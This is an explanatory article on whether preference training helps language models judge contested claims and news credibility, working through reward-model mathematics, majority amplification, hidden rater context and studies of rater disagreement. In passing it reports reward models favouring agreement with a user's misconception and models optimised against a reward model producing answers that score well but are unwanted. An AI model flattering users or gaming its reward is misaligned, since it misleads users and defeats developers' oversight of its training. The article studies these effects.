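# Does preference training help language models judge contested claims and news credibility?

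## Preference training, contested labels and what transfer would mean

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. After the model has been trained on a large part of the public web, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people or another AI system which is better, and adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. This stage accounts for much of what users notice about a chatbot, including that it stays on the question, keeps a courteous tone and declines dangerous requests.

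Users also ask chatbots questions on which people disagree, such as whether a viral claim is false, a headline is misleading or a news site can be trusted. Professional fact-checkers and media-rating organisations answer such questions, and researchers and platforms have begun to use language models for some of this work. It is still an open question whether preference training makes a model better or worse at these judgements.

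There is reason to expect preference training to do harm, because raters reward answers they like, while a fact-check verdict should hold whether or not anyone likes it. Raters who enjoy agreement or mistake fluent prose for knowledge push the model toward agreement and fluency. But raters also mark down errors they notice, and if they reward careful reading and honest doubt, those habits might carry over to disputed claims. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cautions that the answer a rater chooses is often not correct, only better than the alternative. The model learns from the pair even when both answers are wrong.

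### How the training works

A language model starts as a network that predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of one, in text from the web. After this pretraining, it can continue a document but has no particular tendency to answer a question. In an example from Lambert, the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then moves on to Jeb Bush, an internet gambling law and the protection of plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models had the fact, but the later training changed how the model used it.

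Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers write or generate example answers and train the model to imitate them token by token, with the same prediction objective as before. The recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 precursor to ChatGPT, called for about 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them synthetic.

Imitation shows a model what to write and gives it little idea of what to avoid. Preference data supplies the contrast. From many thousands of choices between two answers, developers fit a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number for any answer. The statistics come from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

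$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A score gap of about 0.41 corresponds to a 60/40 split among raters, and a gap of about 2.2 to a 90/10 split. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula limits what a reward model can learn about disputed questions. Because only the gaps between scores count, adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so no score marks an answer as true. The formula also assumes that each answer has a single underlying strength, which raters' choices reflect with some noise. When 60 raters favour one answer and 40 the other, the reward model can record a narrow win, but it cannot record that the 40 shared a political outlook or knew something the 60 did not. Developers often discard other information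 too. Lambert notes that in Anthropic's early work, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each mark to a choice between two answers before fitting the reward model.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

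$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here x is a prompt, y an answer that the model π generates, r the reward model's score, and π_ref the model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's answer probabilities have drifted from the old ones, and β sets how heavily this drift is penalised. Lowering β lets the model move further from its starting point to increase its reward, to the point where an answer preferred by a modest majority of raters can become near-certain. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model optimised hard enough against it will produce answers that score well but that people don't want.

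Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective as RLHF without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It scores an answer y to a prompt x as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much the model has raised the answer's probability above its starting value. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the model to score chosen answers above rejected ones. It is simpler than RLHF and needs less compute, and many open models have used it since late 2023.

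Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a newer training stage, uses an automatic check instead of preferences to mark each answer right or wrong, as with the answer to an arithmetic problem. Most disputed claims cannot be checked this way unless a developer uses published fact-checks as the answer key, in which case the model is being trained directly to judge such claims.

According to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, a model gets almost all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it a format for dealing with users. If so, preference training would change how a model words its verdict on a claim but rarely the verdict itself. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong, and cites pretrained models that learn long chains of reasoning from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and then score higher across a range of reasoning tests. But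 that evidence comes from training with checkable answers. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style, with a smaller gain in capability, so it could change fact-checking verdicts or only their wording.

Developers aim most preference training at general conduct, meaning helpfulness, harmlessness and respect for social norms. This aim is sometimes called "social alignment". The term has an unrelated meaning in the study of groups, where it refers to individuals coming to share a goal or perspective, and McGuinness and Wang (2024) use it that way in *Investigating social alignment via mirroring in a system of interacting language models*. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used it to mean encouraging desirable social behaviour in a model and discouraging undesirable behaviour. They built simulated societies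 of 100 language-model agents on a ten-by-ten grid, had the agents answer contentious questions and revise their answers in response to their neighbours' ratings and comments, and trained a small model on the recorded interactions. Five of their six benchmarks concerned helpful, harmless or moral conduct, where the standard is more or less what people approve of. The sixth, TruthfulQA, asks about common misconceptions, so a popular answer can be wrong.

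### What a label can stand for

Researchers score a model on a judgement task by comparing its answers with labels, which differ in what they record. A label may record a checkable fact, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It may record the verdict of a professional body, such as a fact-checking organisation that works by published rules. Or it may only summarise what a group of raters thought, in which case a single label omits information about how much their opinions varied.

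Hate-speech labels are mostly matters of opinion. Readers disagree over whether the same post is an insult, a joke or a threat, partly because of who they are. A platform can set an official label through its policy, but that does not prove that the readers who took offence, or those who did not, were mistaken. Such labels are contested, meaning that competent raters disagree about them for reasons other than carelessness.

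Fact-checking is only partly like that, because most of the claims fact-checkers examine are about whether something happened. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) built FactCheckQA, a test set of 20,871 English-language claims that they describe as controversial but verifiable. They took verdicts only from verified signatories of the code of the International Fact-Checking Network, which reviews its members every year for non-partisanship and openness about sources, funding and methods. They measure a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers where there is uncertainty or controversy. They treat this as distinct from truthfulness, though the two overlap heavily, because trusted publishers make mistakes.

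Labelling a claim takes judgement about what it means and about when and where it was made. The sentence "Both female Prime Ministers have been Conservatives" was true in the United Kingdom in 2019, but false there in 2023 and false in New Zealand in both years. Another claim in the set held that 19.2 million people in the UK had declined a first Covid-19 vaccine. The fact-checkers called this an overestimate, partly because it counted children who had not been offered one. Anyone can check who was offered a vaccine, but whether someone who wasn't offered one "declined" it depends on how readers understand the word. Most would side with the fact-checkers here, but closer cases are easy to imagine. Almost a third of the verdicts (6,646) map onto neither true nor false. They cover satire, outdated truths, mixtures of true and false statements, and attempts to mislead without lying. In such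 cases, two careful fact-checkers could agree on every fact and still choose different labels.

A news-credibility rating is further from plain fact. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, reviewed 175 papers and report that credibility has no single accepted definition and no standard scale. Some researchers rate a single article and others rate the outlet behind it, and the two ratings can differ because an unreliable site may well publish an accurate story. Low credibility does not imply falsehood either, since the signals that go into a score include bias, persuasion techniques and logical fallacies as well as factual accuracy. When an organisation scores a site against published criteria, some criteria may be checkable, such as whether the site corrects its errors, but the organisation decides how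 much weight each one gets. A model's rating can therefore differ from the organisation's without the model having got a fact wrong.

### One headline, a hundred raters

Suppose 100 people carefully judge a headline, and 60 call it misleading while 40 do not. One model always answers "misleading". Another answers at random, with a 60% chance of "misleading" and a 40% chance of "not misleading".

The constant model matches a randomly drawn rater's label 60% of the time. The proportional model does so 52% of the time, because both labels are "misleading" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and "not misleading" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The constant model is better by this measure, but it gives the impression that nobody disagreed, whereas the proportional model reproduces the spread of opinion exactly. Suppose also that a fact-checking organisation has ruled the headline not misleading.

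| Measure | Always "misleading" | Answers 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a randomly drawn rater | 60% | 52% |
| Agreement with the majority label | 100% | 60% |
| Distance from the raters' share of "misleading" | 40 points | 0 points |
| Agreement with a professional verdict of "not misleading" | 0% | 40% |

The proportional model scores 40% in the bottom row only because its weighted random answers sometimes match the organisation's. But a researcher who reported only one row could conclude that either model was better, depending on the row.

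The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of models on real benchmarks. Of the 14,225 FactCheckQA claims with a plain verdict, 12,515 are false, so a program that answered "false" to everything would be right 88% of the time. Bashlovkina and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's PaLM-2 model. The smallest rejected 96% of the false claims but accepted only 5% of the true ones, while the largest rejected 77% of the false claims and accepted 83% of the true ones. Simple accuracy is therefore about 85% for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, which would make the smallest the better fact-checker. The researchers instead used balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on true and false claims. On that measure, the smallest model gets 51%, close to guessing, and the largest gets 80%. Preference training that only made a model more suspicious or more trusting could raise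 one measure and lower the other without changing what the model knows.

### What a clean test of transfer needs

Transfer is a change, caused by training, in performance on a task the training did not include. To show that preference training transfers to fact-checking, an experimenter needs matched checkpoints, which are saved versions of one model that differ only in the preference stage. Comparing two chatbots from different companies would not isolate the effect of preference training, because they differ in almost everything. Comparing a pretrained model with the finished chatbot is only slightly better, because SFT and any other later stage would also contribute to the difference.

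That comparison might also measure how well each model follows the answer format. The middle-sized PaLM-2 scored 72% in balanced accuracy when Bashlovkina and colleagues read its written "yes" or "no", and 77% when they compared the probabilities the same model assigned to the two words. The wording of the question also affects the results. The model judged 67% of the true claims to be true when asked neutrally, but only 56% when the question began with "I saw something today that claimed". The comparison therefore has to use the same prompts for both checkpoints, preferably in several versions.

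Commercial models seldom allow such a comparison. DeepSeek's R1 went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, then another round of SFT, then a final stage that mixed automatic checks with preference-based rewards. Several 2026 recipes train specialist models and distil them into one. It is hard to say which point in such training counts as "before preference training". Open projects are more useful. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 Think release includes checkpoints and data for each stage, so outsiders could run the experiment.

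To test transfer, the preference data must not contain the task. Developers sometimes build preference pairs automatically, with a correct answer as the chosen one and an incorrect answer as the rejected one. If they did this with disputed claims, a better score would show only that training on fact-checking improves fact-checking. Outsiders can rarely rule this out because, according to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. Fact-check articles in the pretraining text are less of a concern because both checkpoints were trained on them, so they inflate both scores and should leave most of the difference intact.

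The experimenter also has to specify the target in advance, whether that is the truth where someone can establish it, a particular organisation's verdict, or the spread of opinion among raters. Otherwise, if a model shifts from a 60/40 split to always answering "misleading", the experimenter can count the change as either an improvement or a loss.

Liu and colleagues ran a fairly close version of such a test, though that was not their aim. All their methods started from the same base model, LLaMA 7B, and the training data did not cover the topics in TruthfulQA. The base model picked the true answer from a set of options on 28% of the questions. Imitating the simulated society's approved answers through SFT raised that to 34%. Of the preference training methods, an RLHF implementation reached 31% and DPO reached 36%. These gaps are small, and the model is old. The ratings and revisions also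 came from larger OpenAI models, so some of the gain may reflect those models' knowledge. TruthfulQA also tests checkable facts. Bashlovkina and colleagues point out that researchers wrote its statements and non-expert raters labelled them, which means that common sense can settle any controversy.

No published study seems to have scored matched checkpoints from before and after preference training against fact-checkers' verdicts or news-credibility ratings. Bashlovkina and colleagues left the effect of training recipes to future work. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from theory, related tasks and models whose training differed in more than the preference stage.

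## What theory predicts when raters disagree

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, so anyone can calculate what a model would do with a disputed verdict if training worked perfectly. The calculation is easier with a change of notation. The earlier formula used β for the weight on the penalty. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write that weight as 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty and harder optimisation. From here on, β has this second meaning. For a single prompt, the objective is

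$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose the optimiser moves a sliver of probability from one answer to another. At the optimum no such move can help, so the marginal value of extra probability, r(y) − (1/β)(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1), must be the same for every answer. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

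$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{\beta r(y')}}$$

Training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(β × reward), then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to one. An answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, derives it from the same solution, so what follows applies to both methods.

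β measures optimisation pressure. At zero the model stays as it was, and as β grows all the probability gathers on the answer with the highest reward. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, also count additional training steps as pressure, since real training approaches the optimum gradually.

### From a narrow majority to near-certainty

Suppose a model must give verdict A or verdict B on a claim, and 55% of raters prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Dividing the solution for A by the solution for B gives

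$$\frac{\pi^{*}(A)}{\pi^{*}(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\times\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{\beta}$$

The share of answers giving verdict A then depends on β and on where the model started:

| β | A starts at 50% | A starts at 10% | A starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% | 1% |
| 10 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 86% | 36% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

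If the model starts out equally likely to give either verdict, it reproduces the raters' split only at β = 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually set the penalty weight between 0.01 and 0.1, which is a β of 10 to 100. At β = 100, the model would give a verdict favoured by 45% of raters about once in half a billion answers.

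The right-hand column has the opposite problem, because at low β the starting model's bias overrides the raters' majority. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse and reports it in experiments on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. If a model were almost certain to call a claim true after pretraining and SFT, mild disagreement from raters would barely change that.

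These figures assume a single pool of raters, a reward model that recovers the gap exactly, an optimiser that reaches the exact solution, and only two possible answers. Real training meets none of these conditions fully. It usually stops short of the optimum, which softens the effect. But the gap may well be larger than 0.20, because developers often replace the raters' votes on a pair with the majority's choice, and a 55/45 split then looks unanimous. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models gave similar score gaps to pairs that divided raters and pairs that didn't, even when trained on every rater's individual choice.

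Amplification can sometimes help. If the 45% simply misread the claim, turning a 55% majority into 98% of answers removes their mistakes, much as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues make this point about HH-RLHF, an Anthropic preference dataset in which raters disagree 37% of the time and other researchers attribute much of the disagreement to random noise. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that more than 75% of disagreements in two other datasets involved things like the length of an answer, its complexity or an ambiguous request. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some recorded choices may reflect no underlying preference. All of this work concerns ordinary chat answers. Disagreement over contested labels is, by definition, not mainly caused by carelessness, so amplification there would remove less noise and more real disagreement.

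To preserve disagreement among raters, Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts that developers can set separately. One part keeps answers varied, and the other keeps the model close to its starting point. With the variety term at full strength, the model's answers match the raters' split, apart from the starting model's influence. In practice, they got the best results from a compromise between variety and quality, since quality fell as variety rose.

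If amplification dominates, a preference-trained checkpoint should agree with the majority of raters more often than the checkpoint before it, but its distribution of answers should match the raters' less closely. This effect should grow with β. The preference-trained checkpoint should also be poorly calibrated, with probabilities close to 0 or 1 even when its verdict is wrong. It would agree with professional fact-checkers more often on claims where the majority of raters was right, and less often on the rest.

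### One score for raters with different standards

The 55% and the 45% may be applying different standards. One rater might call a headline misleading because it leaves something out, while another uses the word only for false statements. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such differences hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model. It includes who the raters are, what instructions they followed and what they knew.

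In one example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Preference training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another drawn from the set. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as the win rates. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that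 can give any answer any score.

The Borda winner is always the majority's choice when there are two possible verdicts, but it may not be when there are three. If 55% of raters rank the verdicts on a claim as "false", then "needs context", then "true", and the other 45% rank them "needs context", "true", "false", the Borda winner is "needs context", even though most raters ranked "false" first.

| Verdict | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
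|---|---|---|
| "False" | 55% and 55% | 55% |
| "Needs context" | 45% and 100% | 72.5% |
| "True" | 45% and 0% | 22.5% |

Most raters prefer "false" to either alternative, but "needs context" gets the highest reward because no rater ranks it last. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these figures gives "needs context" a reward about 0.53 higher than "false". If the language model was equally likely to give each answer before training, then at β = 10 it would answer "needs context" more than 99% of the time afterward. If the claim is plainly false, preference training has taught the model to hedge when most raters would not.

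Small choices by developers can reverse this result. If they reduce the votes on each pair of answers to the majority label before fitting, answers are ranked by how many head-to-head contests they win, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule, and "false" ranks first. "False" would also rank first if the sampled answers included nine close paraphrases of "needs context", even though no rater had changed their mind. The 55% of raters who want a "false" verdict could also get it by pretending to prefer "true" to "needs context".

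Pooling does less damage when disagreement is only noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the hidden influences vary in the same way for every answer, the learned scores rank answers by their average value to raters. Otherwise the ranking can be wrong, and they show that no method can always recover the average from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues point out that with one comparison per rater, a population in which everyone is indifferent looks identical to one split between two passionate camps. Two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell them apart under mild conditions.

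Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the single score as the preferences of a "mythical" user. They compare the average user satisfaction under RLHF with the highest average that any model equally close to the starting model could achieve. In the worst case, the highest average exceeds RLHF's by a factor that grows exponentially as raters' choices become more decisive. This result concerns satisfaction, and a model that satisfied its users poorly could still be accurate.

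Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy, distributional preference learning, which replaces each answer's single score with a range of possible scores. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that something hidden is affecting the choices. They tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without giving the reward model labels for which was which. The method detected the conflict, since the visible text could explain only 0.53 of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data.

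The researchers also tested the method on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Two versions of the new method initially did slightly worse. When the researchers scored each answer by the bottom end of its range, the rate fell to 20% in one version and 13% in the other, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. In fact-checking, the method could flag a verdict as disputed, but it could not show which side was right. Scoring by the bottom of the range might even make hedging worse, since it favours answers that few raters strongly dislike.

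If hidden context matters, matched checkpoints should show a drift towards verdicts that most raters find acceptable, such as "needs context" or "partly true", including on claims where the evidence is one-sided. Training separate reward models on groups of raters with different standards should then produce different verdicts from the same starting model.

### What a generalisation bound guarantees

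In these examples the raters voted on the verdict itself. In a test of transfer, the preference data would contain no fact-checks, so the reward gap between two verdicts would come from whatever the reward model had learned from other comparisons.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a generalisation bound for the RLHF objective. It limits how far a model trained on n prompts can fall short of the best possible model across all prompts of the same kind. The limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many prompts. The proof assumes that training has access to the true reward and that this reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and answer. The researchers checked the predicted rate in simulations with 24 and 32 features, not on real language models.

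The proof also depends on feature coverage, which means that whatever distinguishes good from bad answers on new prompts must also have varied between answers during training. Suppose the features include courtesy, length and agreement with the evidence. If, for every training prompt, the possible answers all agree with the evidence equally well, training can't determine how much that agreement should count. Li and colleagues don't require complete coverage, but the uncovered part of any new case must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. Chat data may cover the features that matter for fact-checking, since raters often compare answers that differ in accuracy, but the theorem assumes this coverage and cannot establish it.

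Even with perfect coverage, the guarantee applies only to reward. Suppose a claim is false, and under the raters' standards a courteous "needs context" earns 0.9 while a blunt "false" earns 0.7. A better-trained model will give the first answer more reliably, so a fact-checker will mark it wrong more often. The bound still holds, because it doesn't depend on the fact-checker's standard. Li and colleagues warn that a stable training method will carry any bias in its data into the finished model.

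In practice developers have to learn the reward from preferences, which adds another source of error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) includes this in its bound as the reward model's typical error on its training data, multiplied by a coefficient for how far the language model's new prompts and answers have moved from that data. If the typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the coefficient is 3, the bound allows an error of 0.3 from this source, and running RLHF on more prompts does not reduce it. If the preference data contained no prompts of the new kind, the coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

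The assumption of a linear reward also matters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when raters' preferences are mixed, a fitted linear reward can rank one answer below another even though every rater prefers the lower-ranked one. The same few weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, so numerous or lopsided comparisons can outweigh a unanimous one. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the true reward is linear.

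These bounds suggest an experiment to test whether coverage matters. If it does, preference training on comparisons that depend on evidence, such as answers about a supplied document, should improve fact-checking more than training on the same number of comparisons between poems.

### Why preference training could still help

By the same mathematics, preference training can also improve a model's verdicts. A pretrained model may have learned the facts needed to judge a claim but give the right verdict only some of the time. The base Llama model, for example, named the right president and then went off topic. If the right verdict starts at 30% and the reward gap in its favour matches a 60/40 split among raters, the formula predicts that training will raise it to 96% at β = 10, without the model learning any new facts.

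For this to happen on new claims, the reward model must have learned something that tracks correctness. Halpern and colleagues note that people recognise a good answer far more easily than they can specify one, so raters may reward careful use of evidence even if nobody could have written a rule for it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters' judgements of whether an answer was correct agreed almost perfectly with their judgements of its overall quality. That shows raters reward what they believe to be correct, but on a disputed claim they may be wrong, or may favour the verdict that agrees with the user. However, raters can reward an answer for staying within a supplied source without knowing whether the claim is true, and the model could carry that habit over to fact-checking.

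Preference training might also teach a model to apply labels as they are defined. Fact-checkers' categories are often narrower than everyday usage, and a model that uses a different definition of "misleading" will score lower however much it knows about the claims. Raters who reward answers for following detailed instructions could fix this, though Dierking and colleagues found that training models towards one side of a value dispute made them worse at following instructions to take the other.

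If the gain comes from drawing out existing knowledge, it should be largest on claims the earlier checkpoint judged correctly in some attempts, and small on claims it never judged correctly. It should also shrink when the earlier checkpoint gets a few worked examples in its prompt, since examples can draw out the same knowledge. If the gain instead comes from following definitions, changing the definition of "misleading" in the prompt should change the later checkpoint's verdicts in the right direction more often than the earlier one's.

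An experimenter could also distinguish better judgement from a general change in suspicion. Taking logarithms of the two-verdict formula shows that training adds β times the reward gap to the log-odds of "false". If raters merely like a sceptical tone, the gap will be about the same for every claim, so the model will call more claims false but still rank them in the same order of doubtfulness. If training has taught the model to weigh evidence, the gap will be larger for false claims than for true ones, and the ranking will improve.

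## What preference data and reward models reward

Optimisation amplifies whatever raters reward, so it matters how much weight they give to accuracy. Researchers have studied this by comparing people's scores for answers with the number of errors in those answers, and by running test sentences through trained reward models. Few of the test items were fact-checks, but many involved skills used in fact-checking.

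### What a factual error costs

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used a regression to estimate how much each of ten types of error lowered a text's overall rating. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them from four language models. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked.

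Raters penalised answers most for refusing a reasonable request. They only weakly penalised the two faults that matter most in a fact-check: factual errors and misreporting what the prompt said, such as a summary that changes a detail of the article.

One reason may be that factual errors take effort to find. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 on refusals but 0.64 on factual errors. Their general impression of an answer also influenced how they marked errors. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in an answer that the same model had written to a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant but no less accurate, yet the crowdworkers marked more factual errors in it. This complicates the earlier finding that raters' judgements of correctness and quality agree almost perfectly, since liking an answer may lead raters to think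 it correct, rather than the reverse.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, and checked some of the texts for factual errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed errors in general, and more of them when the text was assertive. They reported more errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality (0.68). That doesn't prove that raters reward confidence for its own sake, since a better answer may deserve more confidence.

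If the same bias applies to verdicts, a flat "false" would have an advantage over "the evidence is mixed". This would work against the drift towards hedging that the theory predicts when no rater ranks "needs context" last. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger on disputed claims.

Reward models can also favour formatting over accuracy. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a way to suppress a reward model's response to superficial features such as format. Language models trained on the corrected preference labels scored higher on TruthfulQA in three of four settings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that public reward models favoured agreeing with a user's misconception over correcting it on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

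### Whether a crowd can judge news

Writing for NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, Kane and McCoole (2023) argue in *Why the 'Wisdom of the Crowd' Can't Make Generative AI Safe* that ordinary raters should not give feedback on news. They say a crowd can judge instructions for scrambling an egg but not an answer about whether Covid vaccines work. They argue that people tend to believe news that fits their politics, and that the contractors who rate chatbot answers are often underpaid and poorly trained. They want journalists who apply published criteria to supply the feedback instead. NewsGuard employs such journalists, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

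Kane and McCoole cite research that compared NewsGuard's assessments with the public's and found that fewer than 20% of people could correctly spot a false claim in the news. They also quote a 2021 study in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, which found that crowd-based systems provide some information about news quality, but that their ability to identify false news is limited and varies a lot.

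Preference training relies on comparisons, so a crowd's judgments can be useful even when most of its members are wrong. Suppose 20% of raters doubt an accurate story and 40% doubt a false one. The false story has fooled most raters, but ranking the stories by their share of doubters still puts the accurate one first. The ranking could fail if the errors were partisan and most raters came from one side. Developers could guard against that by recruiting raters from across the political spectrum, or by looking for agreement among people who usually disagree, as X does with Community Notes.

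The evidence that journalists' ratings make a better training signal is thin. Kane and McCoole point to Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used NewsGuard data, and quote a news editor's praise for its answers. They do not compare it with a version trained without the data.

### Pairs that divide raters

Raters often disagree in preference datasets. Zhang and colleagues examined MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs of answers and four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair. After setting aside pairs where raters had at most a slight preference, they found that raters chose opposing answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. They then examined a sample of these pairs by hand to identify the causes of disagreement, allowing more than one cause per pair.

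| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

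The errors category covers mistakes that some raters missed or took less seriously than others. The list has no category for raters who weigh the same evidence and reach different conclusions about the world. A reward model trained on these datasets therefore gets many examples of differing tastes but few of contested labels.

Reward models give divided and undivided pairs similar score gaps, so developers cannot treat a small gap as a warning of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a smaller gap than a randomly chosen undivided one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the single-score reward models got between 0.40 and 0.49.

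Models that predict a range of scores did better, at 0.55 to 0.65. The earlier method of Siththaranjan and colleagues produced the lowest of these figures and also predicted individual raters' choices less accurately than ordinary reward models did. AI judges, which some developers use in place of human raters, were no more sensitive to disagreement. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref picked a winner in 74% of pairs that divided raters and 73% of pairs with high agreement.

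*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin et al., 2024) tested whether reward models do worse when a prompt has several correct answers. Three annotators looked at 150 pairs of answers and estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each one. The predictions of a popular OpenAssistant reward model correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when there was one correct answer and 0.57 when there were several. The model's average error was also larger when there were several, at 26 percentage points compared with 16, so the lower correlation probably isn't just a result of opinion on open questions clustering near an even split.

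On prompts from datasets that the reward model had not trained on, the correlation was 0.69 for prompts with one correct answer (10 pairs) and 0.25 for prompts with several (34 pairs). These figures are more relevant to transfer, because a fact-check would usually be unfamiliar to the model too. But both samples are small, and a 95% confidence interval for the lower correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.54.

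To reduce the problem, Padmakumar and colleagues had Llama 3 70B judge every training pair ten times, then trained the reward model to leave a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the judgments were unanimous. The correlation for prompts with several correct answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The method assumes that a language model can predict how much people would disagree, and the researchers acknowledge that the evidence for this is mixed.

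Forcing raters to choose can also hide that they find both answers acceptable. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another may say 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a study in which 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts on local issues. Each prompt had three answers and three raters, who could accept as many answers as they liked. On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by two or more raters. If developers kept only the most popular answer, they would discard others that a majority had accepted.

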